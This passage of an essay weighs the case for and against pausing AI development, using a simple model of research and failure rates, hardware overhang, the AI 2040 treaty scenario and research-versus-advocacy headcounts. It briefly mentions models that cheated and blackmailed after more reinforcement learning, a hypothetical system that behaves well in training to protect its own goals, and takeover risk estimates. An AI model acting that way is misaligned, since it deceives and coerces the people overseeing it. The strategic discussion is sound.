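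Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would badly hurt alignment research, because researchers make progress by watching a system misbehave, correcting it and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well, so there would have been little left to learn. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 was released in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and mostly produced theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, later admitted that it had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become established because nobody could test them.

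She also expected a real pause to do little to reduce the danger. Some countries would refuse to join, and the researchers who cared least about safety would work for laboratories there, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power abroad. Governments might require safety researchers to get approval for their experiments, in case the results made AI more capable. A pause could also reduce funding for safety research, since AI companies employ many of the field's researchers.

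The next table gives invented numbers for several of these possibilities.

| | *r* | *h* | Chance that methods come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Global pause, research at half speed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Global pause, research at a fifth of its speed | 0.02 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Pause in some countries, research at a fifth of its speed | 0.02 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Restraint that keeps safety research going | 0.10 | 0.12 | 45% |

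In the last row, *h* is slightly higher than in a full global pause because some of the permitted research would leak or help people build more capable systems. That row still has the best outcome in the table because research continues at full speed.

Events since 2023 support part of Belrose's argument. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would have missed the cheating and blackmail that appeared in models trained with more reinforcement learning, and would have had no AI agents able to do alignment research. But her objection is weaker against a pause that begins now, because researchers would keep these newer models and have plenty of failures to study. They would still lack systems trained for years on long real-world tasks, the kind that worry Hubinger most.

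Another reason Belrose expected fast progress without a pause was that developers can see and adjust every connection in an AI model, which nobody can do with a child's brain. If a model were secretly planning murder, she argued, training would probably remove the plan, because it wouldn't help the model earn human approval. This doesn't answer Hubinger's worry about a system that behaves well during training to protect its own goals, since behaving well would earn approval. Developers who can read every number in a model may also still not understand what the numbers mean.

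In a comment, one of Belrose's critics defended a pause as a stop-gap while governments agreed on stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't make the later agreement more likely, and asked whether a pause would be worse than no pause if the agreement never came. In the table, a pause in only some countries gives the worst result, so anyone who supports one as a first step needs a reason to think the other countries will follow.

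Another option is to pause later. AI Impacts lists, among the arguments against slowing down now, the possibility that people do safety work best just before they build a dangerous system. If so, they should get as close to the danger as they can and then stop. Researchers would have better models to study, but little room for error in judging where the danger begins.

### What happens when a pause ends?

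A pause can also make the period after it more dangerous. Belrose noted that most proposals at the time would have stopped the training of stronger models while chips went on improving. Chip performance for a given price had been doubling every 2.5 years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of this improvement, which researchers call a hardware overhang. AI abilities might jump too suddenly for people to learn from smaller mistakes. Scott Alexander describes the same objection in *Pause For Thought*, that gradual progress lets people fix problems in fairly simple systems, so a pause that just replaces it with sudden progress does harm.

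The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. After a two-year pause, chips would be only about 1.7 times as good, although better algorithms could add a lot to that. Ending the pause gradually helps, but Belrose pointed out that it doesn't remove the problem. If governments spread the release of ten years' improvement over the following ten years, while chips kept improving, the hardware available to developers would get 1.74 times as good each year, compared with 1.32 times if nobody had paused.

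The jump matters more to her argument than the earlier table suggests, because the table treats any collapse of the pause as failure. Developers might instead go back to the ordinary race, in which they had a 20% chance of success. A global pause that slowed research to a fifth of its speed would then have a 17% chance of producing the methods and an 83% chance of collapsing into that race. The total chance of success would be 17% + (83% × 20%), or about 33%, compared with 20% without a pause. Slower research alone therefore wouldn't make this pause harmful overall. For that, the jump would also have to reduce the chance of success after a collapse from 20% to below 4%.

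Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) describes a pause that could backfire. It would temporarily forbid large training runs but let developers improve algorithms, train existing models further and add hardware. If developers then found a way round the rule, or the public decided that supporters of the pause had "cried wolf", progress could become much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense.

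Governments could avoid much of this by controlling chips as well as training. The standards Carlsmith prefers, which developers would have to meet again at each level of capability, would help too, because developers would advance in steps and use up any backlog gradually. The standards would have to change if secret projects were catching up. Governments would also need to fund and permit safety research from the start.

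The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a plan of this kind in a detailed scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the agreement as an arms control treaty that still allows research on aligning and controlling AI. AI also keeps advancing during the delay. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview about the plan, say that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Researchers would therefore have increasingly capable systems to study and work with.

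Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it. As one commenter understood the plan, they expect the treaty to collapse eventually and want to slow AI only enough to let alignment research get ahead. In the model's terms, they accept that *h* is above zero and try to keep *r* high. The scenario still depends on the two governments reaching an agreement by 2029.

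### False success and changing rates

A pause can also end because people wrongly believe they have found reliable methods. If this happens at a rate *f*, the chance of real success falls to *r*/(*r* + *h* + *f*). With *f* at 0.05 and the original values of *r* and *h*, the chance drops from 33% to 25%. Better judgement could lower both *h* and *f*, because a society that keeps agreements and examines evidence honestly is less likely to abandon the pause early or accept a bad safety case. Halving both would raise the chance to 40%, even if research went no faster.

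The calculation can include other catastrophes in the same way. Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year barely changes the result because it is much smaller than the other rates.

Neither *r* nor *h* is likely to stay constant. Researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down, or AI may make their work much faster. Restraint may become harder to enforce as algorithms improve, or easier as inspectors gain experience and earn countries' trust. If *r* starts high and falls while *h* starts low and rises, most of the benefit comes in the first few years, which would favour a short, intensive research effort over a plan that needs decades. If only enhanced people or emulations can solve the problem, *r* stays near zero for many years and then rises sharply, so a short pause achieves almost nothing.

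### Where would extra effort do more?

In the starting example, doubling *r* helps exactly as much as halving *h*, so the choice depends on which is easier. The number of people already doing each kind of work is weak evidence of this, but it's almost the only evidence available.

A count of staff at AI safety organisations in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy and campaigning, up from about 300 and 100 three years earlier. Both counts are rough. A member of one university group said it had closer to 18 technical staff than the 10 counted, and someone at a policy centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

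*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. Its author runs a think tank that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which suggests only about 100 of the 500 non-technical staff spend their time trying to persuade people. In 2023, senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, only one mentioned AI takeover. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, reviewed 77 organisations and also concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected.

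The neglect of advocacy is a reason to expect that one more advocate could achieve a lot, but only if persuasion works. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that advocates must repeat their message many times. The result could also mean that persuasion takes a lot of effort. There are some signs of progress. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling about every five and a half months, but discussing a danger takes much less commitment than voting for a treaty.

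The same post uses an earlier estimate by Greenblatt that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% under present conditions and would be about 7% under Plan A. He now expects a smaller reduction. The effect of a donation would depend on how much it raised the chance of Plan A. Using the earlier estimate, a campaign that raised that chance by one percentage point would reduce the risk by 0.38 percentage points. Much of the reduction under Plan A would come from safety research done during the ten years, so the estimate doesn't measure the value of restraint alone.

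Funding figures don't settle the matter either. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and planned to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks of all kinds in 2026, but Manifund doesn't divide these totals between alignment and restraint. New researchers may be easier to find than new advocates. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier.

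Suppose somebody pays for 100 more people, starting from the original one-in-three chance of success. They would increase the number of technical researchers by a sixth, or double the number of advocates:

| Effect of 100 extra people | Chance that methods come first |
|---|---|
| Researchers, if *r* rises in proportion to their number | 37% |
| Researchers, if *r* rises with the square root of their number | 35% |
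| Advocates, if doubling their number cuts *h* by a tenth | 36% |
| Advocates, if doubling their number cuts *h* by a third | 43% |
| Advocates, if they change nobody's decision | 33% |

Any of these assumptions could be right, and they rank the two kinds of work differently. No measurement supports one ranking over another. Researchers can measure how much of a known failure they remove from a model, and campaigners can count the politicians who talk about the danger, but nobody knows how to convert either number into a change in *r* or *h*.
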